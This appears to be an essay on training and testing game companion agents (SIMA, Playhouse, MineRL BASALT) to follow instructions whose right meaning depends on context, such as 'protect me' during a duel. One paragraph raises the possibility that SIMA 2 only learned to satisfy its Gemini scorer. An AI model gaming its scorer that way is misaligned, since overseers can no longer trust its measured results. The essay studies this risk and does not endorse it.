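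The researchers tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, and the reward model was not told which criterion they had used. To measure the effect of this hidden context, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 when the two were combined, which showed that the method had detected the mixture of criteria.

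They then made the reward model more cautious by ranking each answer by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its mean. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A second version of the new method did so for 13.4% when it ranked answers by the bottom 1%, but for 32.1% when it ranked them by the mean, so the improvement depended on how the researchers used the spread. The new method's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model, which the researchers treat as no real loss.

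Caution would do more harm in the game. If the method recovered the payoffs exactly, which comparisons cannot guarantee, and more than one encounter in a hundred was cooperative, the worst 1% of outcomes would be −5 for attacking and −1 for holding back. With two cooperative encounters in a hundred, the agent would therefore hold back in 98 duels to avoid two attacks on friends. That may be right for a companion among traders, but a player who wanted a duelling partner would find the agent useless. A large spread warns that something outside the frames may matter, but it doesn't show which mode the player is in, and careless raters could also produce it.

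### Marking progress during an interaction

Comparing two clips works best when the clips are similar. In open-ended play, one session may involve stacking boxes and the next finding a lamp, so a rater has no good basis for preferring one to the other. Even sessions that start in the same place soon diverge.

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by comparing different moments of the same session. Their agent operated in the Playhouse, a simulated house with furniture and toys, where a human setter gave it instructions or asked it questions for five minutes. Unlike the setters in the SIMA projects, this setter had a body in the game, so she could ask the agent to hand her something or stand beside her.

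Raters later watched the recordings through the agent's eyes, with the dialogue alongside, and marked moments when it made progress towards the instructed goal or moved away from it. They made about 14 marks per session and over five million in total. From these marks, the researchers trained a reward model that gives a score U to everything seen and said up to a given moment. The score should rise across a positive mark, fall across a negative one and stay level where there are no marks. The agent's reward at each step is the change:

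reward = U(up to the next moment) − U(up to now)

This reward model gets more context than one that scores a short clip. Its input includes the earlier dialogue, so it could in principle use an instruction like "leave the red boat alone" that the setter gave two minutes before. The raters still had an advantage because they could move back and forth through the recording. A rater who saw the setter complain at the end could return to the start and mark the mistake there, using information the model would not have at that point.

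The marking instructions favoured behaviour with a visible connection to the request. Raters gave negative marks for clear mistakes, irrelevant actions and knocking over other objects, so some side effects counted. For the order "Put the ball in the box", the instructions listed "The white or the red one?" as an example of a good reply. But the agent couldn't learn much from asking, because during reinforcement learning the researchers replayed a setter's recorded actions, which stayed the same whatever the agent did. The setter could not answer a question that the original agent hadn't asked, a limitation that Abramson and colleagues point out.

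They also made failure examples by pairing some recordings with an instruction from a different session. A recording of the agent carrying a duck to the shelf might be paired with an instruction to count the chairs, and the reward model learned to give it a low score. This teaches the model that the same behaviour can be right for one instruction and wrong for another. To learn about the trader and the monster, it would need examples where the instruction stays the same but the situation changes.

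Marking behavior moment by moment may also make agents short-sighted. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent may avoid an action that raters have often marked as a step backwards, even when it is the only way to reach a later goal. For example, a player who wants to trap a zombie in a pit needs her companion to let it come closer, but a rater who doesn't know the plan could easily mark that as a mistake. Correct waiting may also go unmarked, because raters marked events and a companion that rightly stands still for ten seconds may give them nothing to mark.

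The method worked well for the tasks people set in the Playhouse. In live sessions, the trained agent succeeded 89% of the time, which the paper gives as 93% of the human level in one place and 92% in another. The researchers also trained agents on hard-coded rewards for six simple tasks. Those agents did well at the six tasks but poorly with instructions people made up, so the human judgements captured something the hard-coded rewards missed. These results don't test a change of game mode, because the house had nothing to compete for.

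### SIMA 2's automatic judges

SIMA 2 learned from two kinds of automatic judgement at different stages. The first was a set of automated checks used in reinforcement learning, each tied to a saved game state and an instruction. The SIMA Team added to the tasks that contractors had suggested by running the checks on recordings of human play to find moments of success, then pairing each moment with a nearby game state.

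This format could handle context. The team could pair "protect me" with two saved states, one with a monster approaching and one with the trader approaching, and write a different check for each. The agent would then have to tell the two states apart to earn its reward. The team does not report building pairs like this, and somebody would have to decide what the player wants in each state before writing the check.

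The second kind of judgement comes from a Gemini model and needs no task-specific check. The model receives a video of the attempt and the goal in words, without any data from inside the game, and gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The scoring rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so without unnecessary actions. The SIMA Team adjusted the prompt until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. In the side-by-side comparisons the team describes, people chose the attempt that carried out the instruction more successfully.

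Penalising unnecessary actions makes sense when the player tells the agent to gather berries and it wanders off. The penalty is riskier when the order is "protect me". Walking over to see what the stranger is carrying might be a waste of time or the most useful thing the agent could do, depending on things the player may know and the video may not show. The team doesn't publish the full rubric, so outsiders can't check how it treats a pause to look or ask.

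The team used this scorer to let SIMA 2 improve by itself in ASKA, a Viking game excluded from its earlier training. At first, the agent passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. After several rounds of attempting the tasks and training on its scored attempts, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. But the same Gemini scorer provided both the training signal and these results, so it is unclear how much the agent improved at the tasks and how much it only learned to satisfy the scorer.

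Some independent evidence suggests that the agent gained real skill. In a fuller version of the experiment, another Gemini model also chose the tasks. When members of the team then instructed the resulting agent themselves, it got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. But during practice, only models had set its tasks and scored its attempts, so there was no person whose unstated wishes it could have learned to respect.

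The judges in these projects had different information to work with:

| Judge | Information it received | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking rule, Jelley and colleagues | Pad reached and time taken | A fixed order of outcomes |
| Reward model, Jelley and colleagues | Up to ten seconds of images | Predicted ranking |
| Raters, Abramson and colleagues | The whole recording, with dialogue | Progress towards the instruction |
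| Reward model, Abramson and colleagues | Images and dialogue so far | Predicted marks |
| Setter in live tests, Abramson and colleagues | The session she took part in | Whether the agent succeeded |
| Gemini scorer, SIMA Team | Video and a written goal | Completion and directness |

The setter was the only person in the table who had given the instruction. If she had said "the cup" but meant the blue one, she could count the wrong cup as a failure, while a rater watching later might have marked it as progress. She judged the agent in the final evaluation, after it had learned from the raters' marks.

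## How tests decide whether the agent did what was meant

If a test scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent told to "cut the carrot on the cutting board" could pass without reading the instruction, because there is little else to do with those objects. Abi Raad and colleagues raised this problem when they designed the tests for SIMA 1. Their remedy is to choose scenes that allow many different actions and, ideally, to give several instructions from the same starting state. If the agent still cuts the carrot when told to put the knife on the board, it is responding to the scene rather than the instruction.

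The version of SIMA 1 that received no language did much worse than the full agent on these tests, so an agent could not pass most of the tasks just by doing the obvious thing.

Robot researchers still run into the carrot problem, where a policy can succeed without using its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) hid the instructions from a robot policy and tested it on 24 tabletop tasks. The policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a version that received them, because the training and test scenes were so alike that the image nearly always revealed the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses much the same remedy as SIMA 1, giving robots new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. The robots often repeated the behaviour they had practised there. In *CAST* (2025), extra objects made it impossible to infer the task from the image, and an ordinary policy wavered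 between, say, putting something in the pot and putting it on the cloth. A policy also trained on alternative instructions succeeded twice as often.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy whose training data paired the word "red" with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object on top, the arm could still move down in response to the word.

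SIMA 1 checks whether an agent follows instructions by giving it different instructions in the same scene. This catches an agent that ignores the instruction, but an agent that always responds to "protect me" by attacking whoever comes near could still pass. To catch that agent, a test has to keep the instruction the same and change the situation, the game mode or the player's goal.

### Reading the game, reading the screen and asking people

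Where researchers control the software, a program can check the state of the world directly. For "lift the green cube", it checks whether the green cube has left the ground. Abi Raad and colleagues made many of these tests stricter by adding distractor objects. The agent fails as soon as it handles one, even if it might have gone on to lift the right cube. This detects an agent that tries everything within reach. Other tests interrupt one goal with another and check that the agent switches, which detects an agent that is slow to drop an old order.

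Commercial games seldom expose their internal state, so for No Man's Sky and Valheim the researchers used software that reads text on the screen. If the instruction is to collect wood, for example, the game displays a message when the agent picks some up. This method takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it works only for events that trigger a message. No message appears when an agent obeys "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot". Messages also leave out the circumstances, so the one for wood could look the same if the agent had pulled down the player's fence to get it.

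For all other tasks, people judge a video of the attempt. The SIMA 1 judges had each played the game they were rating for at least 16 hours, and typically five of them rated each video. They failed an agent that did irrelevant things first, even if it then completed the task. They also rated experienced human players, without knowing they were human. These players lost marks under the same rule, for example by opening the starship menu when told to recharge the mining beam.

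Using five judges instead of one reduces careless errors. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of the five is right 94% of the time. But all five may make the same mistake if none of them knows a relevant fact, such as that a duel was agreed before the video began.

In the commercial games, three trained copies of SIMA 1 each tried every task once. Three attempts per task are enough for an average over hundreds of tasks, but too few to identify a situation in which the agent always fails, because an agent that succeeds half the time will fail three attempts in a row one time in eight.

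### Knowing when a task is over

In SIMA 1's tests, an agent succeeded as soon as the right text appeared on the screen, so it could pass by opening the correct menu on its way to somewhere else. The SIMA Team made three changes to these tests for SIMA 2, one of which requires the text to stay on the screen for several seconds in tasks where that makes sense. An agent is more likely to meet this requirement if it stops once it considers the task complete.

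Some tasks also limit the number of actions the agent may take after finishing. STEVE-1 would probably do badly on these tasks because it pursues a goal until another replaces it. The limit matters in real use because an agent that keeps digging after it has the dirt it was asked for may spoil what the player wants to do next.

The team also added many more chained tasks, in which each instruction arrives after the agent has completed the previous one. The agent must complete every step to pass. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will complete a chain of five only 59% of the time.

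All three changes suit instructions that have an end, but "Protect me" is open-ended, so a companion should keep guarding the player after the first fight.

### House-building in a Minecraft village

The MineRL BASALT competition, held in 2021 and 2022, gave Minecraft agents a written description of each task and had people judge the results. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) explained why they wanted a game with no fixed objective. In many Atari games, a wrong move kills the player, so an agent that only seeks novelty tends to do well even if it never sees the score. It can learn what to do from the game itself. They hoped that agents would eventually help on public Minecraft servers while following each server's norms.

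The four tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a village house. The house had to match the style of the village and stand in an appropriate place, and the agent was not to harm the village. The organisers' examples of harm included damaging houses or farms, attacking villagers and taking animals from existing pens.

Under these conditions, similar acts can be right or wrong. The agent may break a block that it put in the wrong place, but not one in a neighbour's wall. It may kill a pig that wanders into a pen meant for sheep, but it may not take a sheep from a villager.

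Human judges read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task in the same world, and picked the better one or called a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The scores are relative to the other entries on the same task, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in the 2021 BASALT competition. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the top three teams used very different methods and did well on different tasks. Even the best agents found caves far less reliably than people do. All the entries scored about the same on the house task. Across the competition, the judges called 80% of comparisons a draw.

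The 2022 competition also included two expert human players. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these scores, where zero is the average on that task:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
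| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp's lead on the house task came largely from scripts. The team wrote fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors, and used image recognition to find flat ground. The rules allowed this, but it meant the team, not the agent, had interpreted much of the description. A good house is evidence that either the team or the agent understood the task, but the judges could not tell which from a video. The organisers were aware of this problem and gave separate prizes for interesting research.

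Afterwards, the organisers released the recordings and judgements. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks and 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges. The judges also answered separate questions about each pair, such as which player seemed more human and which did less harm. No algorithm beat the human experts on any of these questions. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as people did, but it chose worse places and took worse pictures, differences that a simple record of success would not have shown.

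Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check whether judges' answers make sense. It should do badly on every question except the one about harm, where it presumably does well because it achieves so little. A test of side conditions therefore has to score the task as well, or an agent that builds nothing will get the best score in a village-building task.

All these scores are from 2022, and current agents might do much better. BASALT is still useful because its house task partly covers what SIMA 1's remedy leaves out, since the same description calls for a different house in a desert village than in a snowy one, and the agent starts with materials for several kinds. However, the agent can see which kind of village it is in, and the rules and the organisers' wishes never change, so the test doesn't include cases like a player who wants to raid the village.

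### Safe instructions in unsafe scenes

Safety researchers have come closer to testing one instruction in different contexts. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) includes 760 household examples set in either ordinary or dangerous situations. For example, an instruction to heat food in the microwave is harmless unless there is a knife inside. The tested models had difficulty detecting the danger, and did even worse on these household tasks than on the rest of the benchmark.

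*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) defines such cases exactly. Let h equal 1 if the information in the brackets is enough to conclude that carrying out the instruction would be unsafe, and 0 if it isn't. With y for the instruction, K for the agent's general knowledge and o for what it observes, the cases of interest are those where

h(y, K) = 0 and h(y, K, o) = 1.

In one example, the instruction is to turn on a switch. The switch powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk, so an agent that looks around can foresee a fire. The paper reports that earlier safety tests for embodied agents consist almost entirely of instructions that sound dangerous by themselves.

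The duel goes one step beyond this definition. Suppose h now records whether the information is enough to conclude that the player doesn't want the action, and m and g are again the game mode and her goal. If nothing on the screen reveals the duel, then

h(y, K, o) = 0 and h(y, K, o, m, g) = 1.

Looking around more carefully would not help here.

*GuardianBench* (2026) keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction, with 3,024 examples that pair a safe and an unsafe instruction. Its scoring method would suit a test of intent. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both instructions correctly, so a model that approves everything gets half the instructions right but earns no credit. The main models it tested averaged 24.1% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing on each instruction.

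### Keeping the words and changing the game

A test of context-dependent intent could start with one instruction in one situation, then change the state, the mode or the player's goal, one at a time. Players would say what they want the companion to do in each version, and the score would depend on whether its behaviour changes when they say it should.

Here are invented results for two agents that always get the instruction "protect me". The player is exploring in a cooperative survival game when an armed man attacks her.

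| What changes | New situation | What players want | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The man attacks | Fight him | 100% | 75% |
| State | A zombie attacks instead | Fight it | 100% | 75% |
| Goal | She is delivering goods | Fight him | 100% | 75% |
| Mode | She has agreed to a duel with him | Stay out | 0% | 75% |
| **Average** | | | **75%** | **75%** |

Agent A fights in every case. It fails every time there is a duel, but its average is the same as Agent B's. The average also depends on how often each situation appears in the test. If duels made up only 5% of the attempts, Agent A would score 95% and look much better than Agent B without having learned anything about duels.

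Scoring attempts in pairs distinguishes Agent A from Agent B. Each pair contains one attempt from the first row and one from the duel, and the agent gets credit only if it gets both right. Agent A scores 0%, and Agent B scores about 56% if its mistakes are independent. The two middle rows are controls, because the situation changes but the right behaviour doesn't. Without them, an agent that switches between fighting and standing back for irrelevant reasons could look sensitive to context.

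Agent B has the better pair score, but it fails to defend the player in a quarter of real attacks, so someone who never duels would be safer with Agent A. The results should therefore give the success rate in every context, along with the pair score.

The test also has to give the agent a fair chance to find out about the duel. The two players might agree to it in the game's chat ten minutes earlier, or bow to each other before drawing their swords. Running the same scene with and without this clue would show whether the agent uses it.

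Once players have said what they want, ordinary checks can do most of the scoring. In the duel, a program could check whether the companion injured the opponent, and researchers could repeat the scene from saved games as often as they like. Getting the players' answers is harder. Players should answer before they see what the agent does, because a player whose companion has just won her a fight may decide that she wanted help after all.

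Players will also disagree, as they did about the attack on the wedding. If 19 players out of 20 want the companion to stay out of a duel, the test can treat that as the right answer for a newcomer whose wishes the agent doesn't know. If the split is 11 to 9, following the majority would go against what nearly half the players want. The test should then give the agent some evidence of what its own player wants, such as how she reacted to help in an earlier duel, and score the agent against her answer.

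## Why one instruction and one response is a poor model of play

Tests can give an agent the same instruction in a different situation on each attempt, but in a real session the situation changes while the agent is still following the instruction. A player who says "guard the base while I mine" may be underground for ten minutes, and the right way to guard it can change several times before she is back. Most training methods for game agents leave little room for this because they use a single-turn framing, which treats the task as one complete instruction, one response and one judgement of that response.

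### Where the framing comes from and what it assumes

The model of one instruction and one response comes from work on language models, where it often fits. For example, someone asks for a summary, the model writes one, and a rater compares it with another summary of the same text. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes this single-turn setting as the main focus of research on learning from preferences up to that point.

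Game researchers openly borrowed the one-instruction, one-response format from language and image models. Lifshitz and colleagues modelled STEVE-1 on instruction-tuned language models and took its two-step design from unCLIP, the method behind the image generator DALL·E 2. But a picture is finished once it appears, whereas a game keeps changing while the agent acts. STEVE-1 does train on changes of goal, but these come at random moments, so they can teach it only to follow a new goal it is given, not to detect when it needs one.

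Jelley and colleagues treated the agent's first view of the game as the prompt, and this framing also influenced their choice of training method. Because each run had a single reward at the end, they saw no need to work out which moments had earned it. That is sensible for a ten-second run to a jump pad. But if a companion guarded a base for ten minutes and got a low score, nobody could tell from the score which minute had gone wrong.

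SIMA 2's reinforcement learning tasks also pair one instruction with one response. In use, SIMA 2 follows this format less strictly, since it remembers earlier instructions and, as the SIMA Team reports, can ask a question when a request is ambiguous.

When applied to a game, the model of one instruction and one response assumes that the instruction is complete, the goal stays the same, the user waits, the response ends, and one judgement can cover it. "Chop down that tree" comes close to meeting all five assumptions, but "guard the base while I mine" meets none of them. The second instruction doesn't specify which visitors are welcome. The player's wishes will change if someone chases her home. She is busy mining while the companion acts, and guarding has no natural end. If the companion saves her life but kills her trader, a single score would hide one of those outcomes.

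Researchers on other kinds of agent have begun to question the same assumptions. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that work on single-session conversations often assumes a definite goal and an unchanging user. Over many sessions, people bring up different tasks, some without a clear endpoint, and their larger goals change. *Calm Agent* (2026) describes an interface for people who carry on with their own work while an agent runs, rather than wait for it, and who return now and then to check on it, adjust something or revise the goal.

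### A bandit and a hidden goal

The usual mathematical model of the single-turn framing is the contextual bandit, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos. A context c arrives, the agent gives a response y, it receives a reward r(c, y), and the episode is over. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

maximise E[r(c, y)], with c drawn from a fixed distribution and y from π(y | c)

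Lang and colleagues describe single-turn preference training as a decision process that lasts one step, in which the next context does not depend on the last response. Theorists still start from this model. For example, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) uses it and adds a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model.

Even a long answer counts as one step. Lang and colleagues point out that each word can be treated as a step instead, but then the environment does almost nothing, because the next state is just the old text plus the new word. In a game, the world can change between two key presses, as when a trader walks through the gate.

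Research on household robots offers a better starting point. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, model a helper that can see the state of the home and what a person does there, but not her goal. Their model also lets the goal change, with probability

P(g′ | s, g, a, s′)

where g and g′ are her goals before and after the helper's action a, and s and s′ are the states of the world. What she wants next can therefore depend on what has just happened, including what the helper did. This could describe the player who wants a castle only after her companion has built a tower. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) also hides the user's goal from the robot but keeps it constant.

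An agent in such a world has to keep a belief b, which gives each possible goal a probability. With instructions included, the update at time t is

bₜ(g′) ∝ P(yₜ, uₜ | g′, sₜ) · Σ P(g′ | g, events) · bₜ₋₁(g)

where yₜ is what the player says (usually nothing), uₜ is what she does, and the sum runs over her possible earlier goals g. The sum allows for a change of goal since the last moment. The factor before it favours goals that explain her words and actions well. An instruction enters this formula as evidence about the goal, in the same way as a drawn sword or a run for the gate.

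Suppose a companion has seen its player welcome help in so many fights that it is 99.9% sure she wants help in the next one. She then bows to an armed friend, which she is 20 times as likely to do when she wants to fight alone as when she wants help. If the companion assumes that her goal never changes, the bow raises the probability that she wants to fight alone from 0.1% to only 2%. If it allows a 10% chance that the friend's arrival changed her mind, the same bow raises the probability to 69%. An agent that assumes a constant goal needs more evidence to revise its estimate the longer it has played with someone.

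A bandit model can still assign a score to ten minutes of play, and that score could be fair if the judge knew everything the player wanted at each moment. But the model has no steps between the prompt and the score, so it can't represent a change in the goal, a moment when the player could have objected and didn't, or a later decision for the agent to keep open.

### Ten minutes at the base

Suppose the player gives her order and goes down into the mine.

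| Minute | Event | What the order implies | What she wants | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She leaves | Guard the base | The same | The order |
| 3 | A trader comes to the gate | Keep him out | Keep him there until she returns | She invited him yesterday |
| 6 | She runs home with two raiders behind her | Stay at the base | Leave the gate and help her | The raiders and her low health |
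| 9 | She starts a duel with a friend in the yard | Drive off the armed man | Stay out of it and watch the gate | She challenged him over voice chat |

At minute 3, the right action depends on the trader, whom the player knew about when she gave the order but didn't think to mention. At minute 6, the companion can see everything it needs on the screen, but if it took "guard the base" literally, it would watch from the wall while she died. She wanted the base guarded to keep herself and her belongings safe, and her safety is now a reason for the companion to leave it.

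The raid three minutes earlier makes the duel harder for the companion to judge. An armed man is again attacking the player near her gate, and the companion was right to fight last time. If it remembers the raid but hasn't heard the challenge, that memory makes it more likely to intervene in the duel by mistake.

The player and the companion make decisions at the same time. With the raiders behind her, the player might run for the gate, and the companion should then hold it open and shut it after her. If she turns to fight instead, the companion should go to her. But if she runs in as the companion runs out, the gate is left open and unattended. The single-turn framing can't describe this problem because it assumes that the prompt and the response happen one after the other.

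### Orders that stay in force

"Guard the base" tells the companion to start now, but most of the work depends on someone turning up. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* distinguishes commands that apply to the current situation from commands that name a situation and tell the agent what to do when it arises. The paper's agent could handle a single conditional command, but not a hypothetical situation that continued over several instructions. It would have had trouble with "If raiders come, bar the gate. Then ring the bell", where the agent should also ring the bell only if raiders come.

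In *Long-term Task-oriented Agent*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) turn standing requests into stored triggers. If a user wants a ticket that isn't available yet, the agent records her conditions, stays silent until something meets them, and then contacts her. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, succeeded in 64% of the simple cases that required silence at the end. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,052 synthetic dialogues, it succeeded in 98%.

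In the harder cases, the user changed her requirements after the agent's first message. A larger fine-tuned model completed 85% of these and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 72%, a difference of seven cases out of 54. A language model played the user and always announced the change. A trigger such as "someone comes to the gate" would alert the companion to the trader, but the companion would still need to know he was welcome.

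It is also unclear when the order ends. In Shi and colleagues' system, a task stays open until the user says she is satisfied or gives up. This works for a ticket search, but players seldom tell a companion that it may stop guarding, so the order would still apply during the duel. Taken literally, "while I mine" would end the order too early, whenever she came up for a minute to drop off ore.

Players could set some limits in advance. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes letting users forbid an agent to stay after finishing its task, start new activity unasked, or extend its presence beyond the original task. A similar setting could stop a companion from wandering off to improve the base once its player is home. But a companion forbidden to do anything beyond its original task would also stay at the gate while the raiders caught its player.

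When orders conflict, the newest one usually matters most. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (2023) has a language model select the standing instructions that apply to a request and gives priority to what the user has just said. If the player shouts "help me" at minute 6, the companion goes to her under this rule. The rule doesn't specify whether the companion should go back to the gate afterwards, and it gives no guidance at minute 3, when she says nothing.

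### What silence is worth

Suppose the companion turns the trader away and hears no complaint from the player. Whether her silence suggests approval depends mainly on whether she could see what happened. Assume she would object 80% of the time if she minded and saw it, and never if she didn't mind. The companion starts with a 50% probability that she minds.

If she is standing beside it, the probability that she stays silent is 0.2 if she minds and 1 if she doesn't, so her silence lowers the probability that she minds from 50% to 17%. If she is in the mine and has a one in ten chance of noticing, the probability that she stays silent is 0.92 even if she minds, so her silence lowers the probability that she minds only from 50% to 48%. A companion that treated the two silences alike would conclude from her absence that she dislikes traders.

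People can also mean different things by silence. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2015 experiment by Cederborg and colleagues in which people trained an agent by giving it feedback. The researchers could change what the trainers meant by silence by telling them that the agent would take it as praise or as criticism, and the agent did well only if it interpreted silence the way they meant it. Few players will have told their companion what their silence means.

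### Acts that cannot be undone

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies how an assistant should act before it knows what the human wants. At each step the human either reveals the full goal or does nothing, and the assistant expects to learn it eventually. The companion is in this position between minute 3, when the trader arrives, and minute 6, when the player comes home.

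Suppose it is 95% sure that the man at the gate is a thief. Killing him is worth +2 if he is one and −20 if he is the trader, so it averages

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = +0.9.

Making him wait outside scores −0.5. The player then returns and identifies him, and treating him correctly scores +2 in either case, for a total of +1.5. Waiting is therefore better than killing him, even though killing him has a positive average score. In a bandit, nothing follows the response, so making him wait would score −0.5 and the companion would kill him.

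*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) shows a related effect in a puzzle with doors, keys and gems. One helper averaged the cost of each action over all the likely goals. Another picked a goal at random, according to its probability, and followed the best plan for it. When the most efficient plan for the most likely goal would have put a second goal out of reach, the averaging helper kept both within reach, and picking at random was less safe. But in one problem where the inferred probabilities were wrong, averaging failed and picking at random sometimes helped. Keeping options open protects only the goals that the agent considers possible, so a companion that had ruled out traders would have no reason to make the man wait.

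### When people change their minds

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle interruptions in the middle of a task. It takes 165 tasks on websites, such as online shops and maps, and splits each into an initial request and a later message that adds, corrects or withdraws something. The message arrives after the agent has taken 60% of the steps it would have needed or used without it. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 22 of the tasks without the added detail and 91 with it, and only one task went from success to failure.

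So when the agent could do the task at all, it could usually make use of a correction. But the test is easier than its title suggests, because the user doesn't really change her mind. The researchers required the request and the message together to mean the same as the original task, so the goal was fixed from the start and the user described it in parts. The message also never made earlier work useless. In play, when the player is chased home, the companion may have to abandon a half-built wall without anyone sending it a message.

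Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, studied unannounced changes of goal. A robot and a person cook together from 30 known recipes, and the person may switch dishes partway through. The robot tracks several selections of her past actions. When none of them fits a recipe, it concludes that she has switched and looks for earlier actions that still suit a new dish. In a demonstration with one of the researchers, the person began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot quickly inferred that she was making a parfait. A competing method, which updates its belief much like the formula above but relies on a short history of actions, did not infer this until the final step.

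The new method also did better than this competing method in simulations that covered all 870 pairs of different recipes. But the kitchen is much simpler than a game, because the robot has a complete list of possible goals, the two cooks take turns, and neither may wait. In a game, a player can think of a goal that isn't on any list, and a companion often helps her most by waiting.

### Chat also has many turns

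Someone might object that this criticism is out of date, because people hold long conversations with language models and developers train for them. Lang and colleagues did so by comparing whole conversations instead of single replies, because a chatbot that asks for more details can look worse than one that answers at once until the rater sees what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it.

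In the main experiment, a teacher model had to explain a topic to a student model with its own way of learning. The researchers trained some teachers on judgements of single turns and others on judgements of complete lessons. Gemini Ultra then compared the teachers. In the larger of two model sizes, it preferred the whole-lesson teachers to the single-turn ones 82% of the time when they were trained with ordinary preference training, and more than 90% of the time when they were trained with the researchers' own method. In the smaller size, the figures were 55% and 72%. Because Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences, the results show that the method learned what Gemini Ultra favours in a lesson, but not that people would learn more from these teachers.

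Training on complete conversations solves part of the problem, because an early action can get credit for what it makes possible later. A companion trained this way could learn that keeping the trader waiting helps later. But the topic and the student's preferences stay fixed throughout each lesson, the speakers alternate, and one comparison at the end covers the whole conversation. The mathematics allows a judge to consider a change of mind that shows in the transcript, but these conversations were not designed to include one.

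Later work has kept the goal fixed. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) trains models on school mathematics questions that arrive in several messages, some adding information and others refining it, but the number of messages doesn't change the answer. Shi and colleagues describe another method, CollabLLM, which uses simulated collaboration to estimate each reply's long-term contribution. For embodied agents, Abramson and colleagues had already replaced a single verdict in 2022 by having raters mark progress throughout a session.

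### Putting the context in the prompt

One more sentence would have prevented the failure at minute 3: "A trader is coming, keep him here." Many failures of this kind are as easy to fix, and a game could add facts such as the formal mode automatically. But the player couldn't have mentioned the duel at minute 0 because she hadn't thought of it yet.

The prompt could also grow during the session. Jelley and colleagues allow theirs to include earlier observations and actions. At the limit, the prompt would contain everything the agent has seen and heard so far, and an agent with the hidden-goal model would have no more information than that. The objection is therefore correct about the input.

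Keeping the record and scoring the responses remain difficult. A challenge over voice chat reaches the prompt only if the agent can hear it, and when the record grows too long, some remarks have to be chosen and dropped. Both *Calm Agent* and the system of Shi and colleagues maintain a structured record of the goal, its constraints and the state of the task, but they rely on the user to say when the goal has changed. And if training still rewards each response by itself, the companion has no incentive to make the trader wait, even with a complete prompt, because the benefit comes after the response has ended.

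### Leaving it to a planner

A planner could handle the whole timeline with short instructions: stand at the gate, keep the man talking, run to the player, step back from the duel. The agent that carries them out would not need the reasons for them. STEVE-1's prompt chaining and Gemini Pro's control of SIMA 2 both work roughly this way, and let agents with a horizon of seconds work on much longer tasks.

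The planner then has to make every hard decision in the timeline. It must have information about the invitation, weigh the base against the player's life and recognise a duel. It must also withdraw some instructions before the agent finishes them, since "stand at the gate" is never complete. SIMA 2's chained tests don't cover early withdrawal, because they always let the agent finish a step before giving it the next. The human players who took the same tests for comparison received all the steps at the start, which was possible only because no later step depended on what happened along the way.

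### The case for short commands

The player could also do the planning herself. "Keep him here", "help me" and "stay out of this" are short enough for an agent like SIMA, and a researcher can check whether the agent obeyed. Many players may prefer a companion that does exactly what they say, because they can predict it. An agent that can't reach the player when she calls won't manage the harder parts of the timeline either. Success rates doubled between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2, which is real progress, and the researchers could see it because their tasks had clear results.

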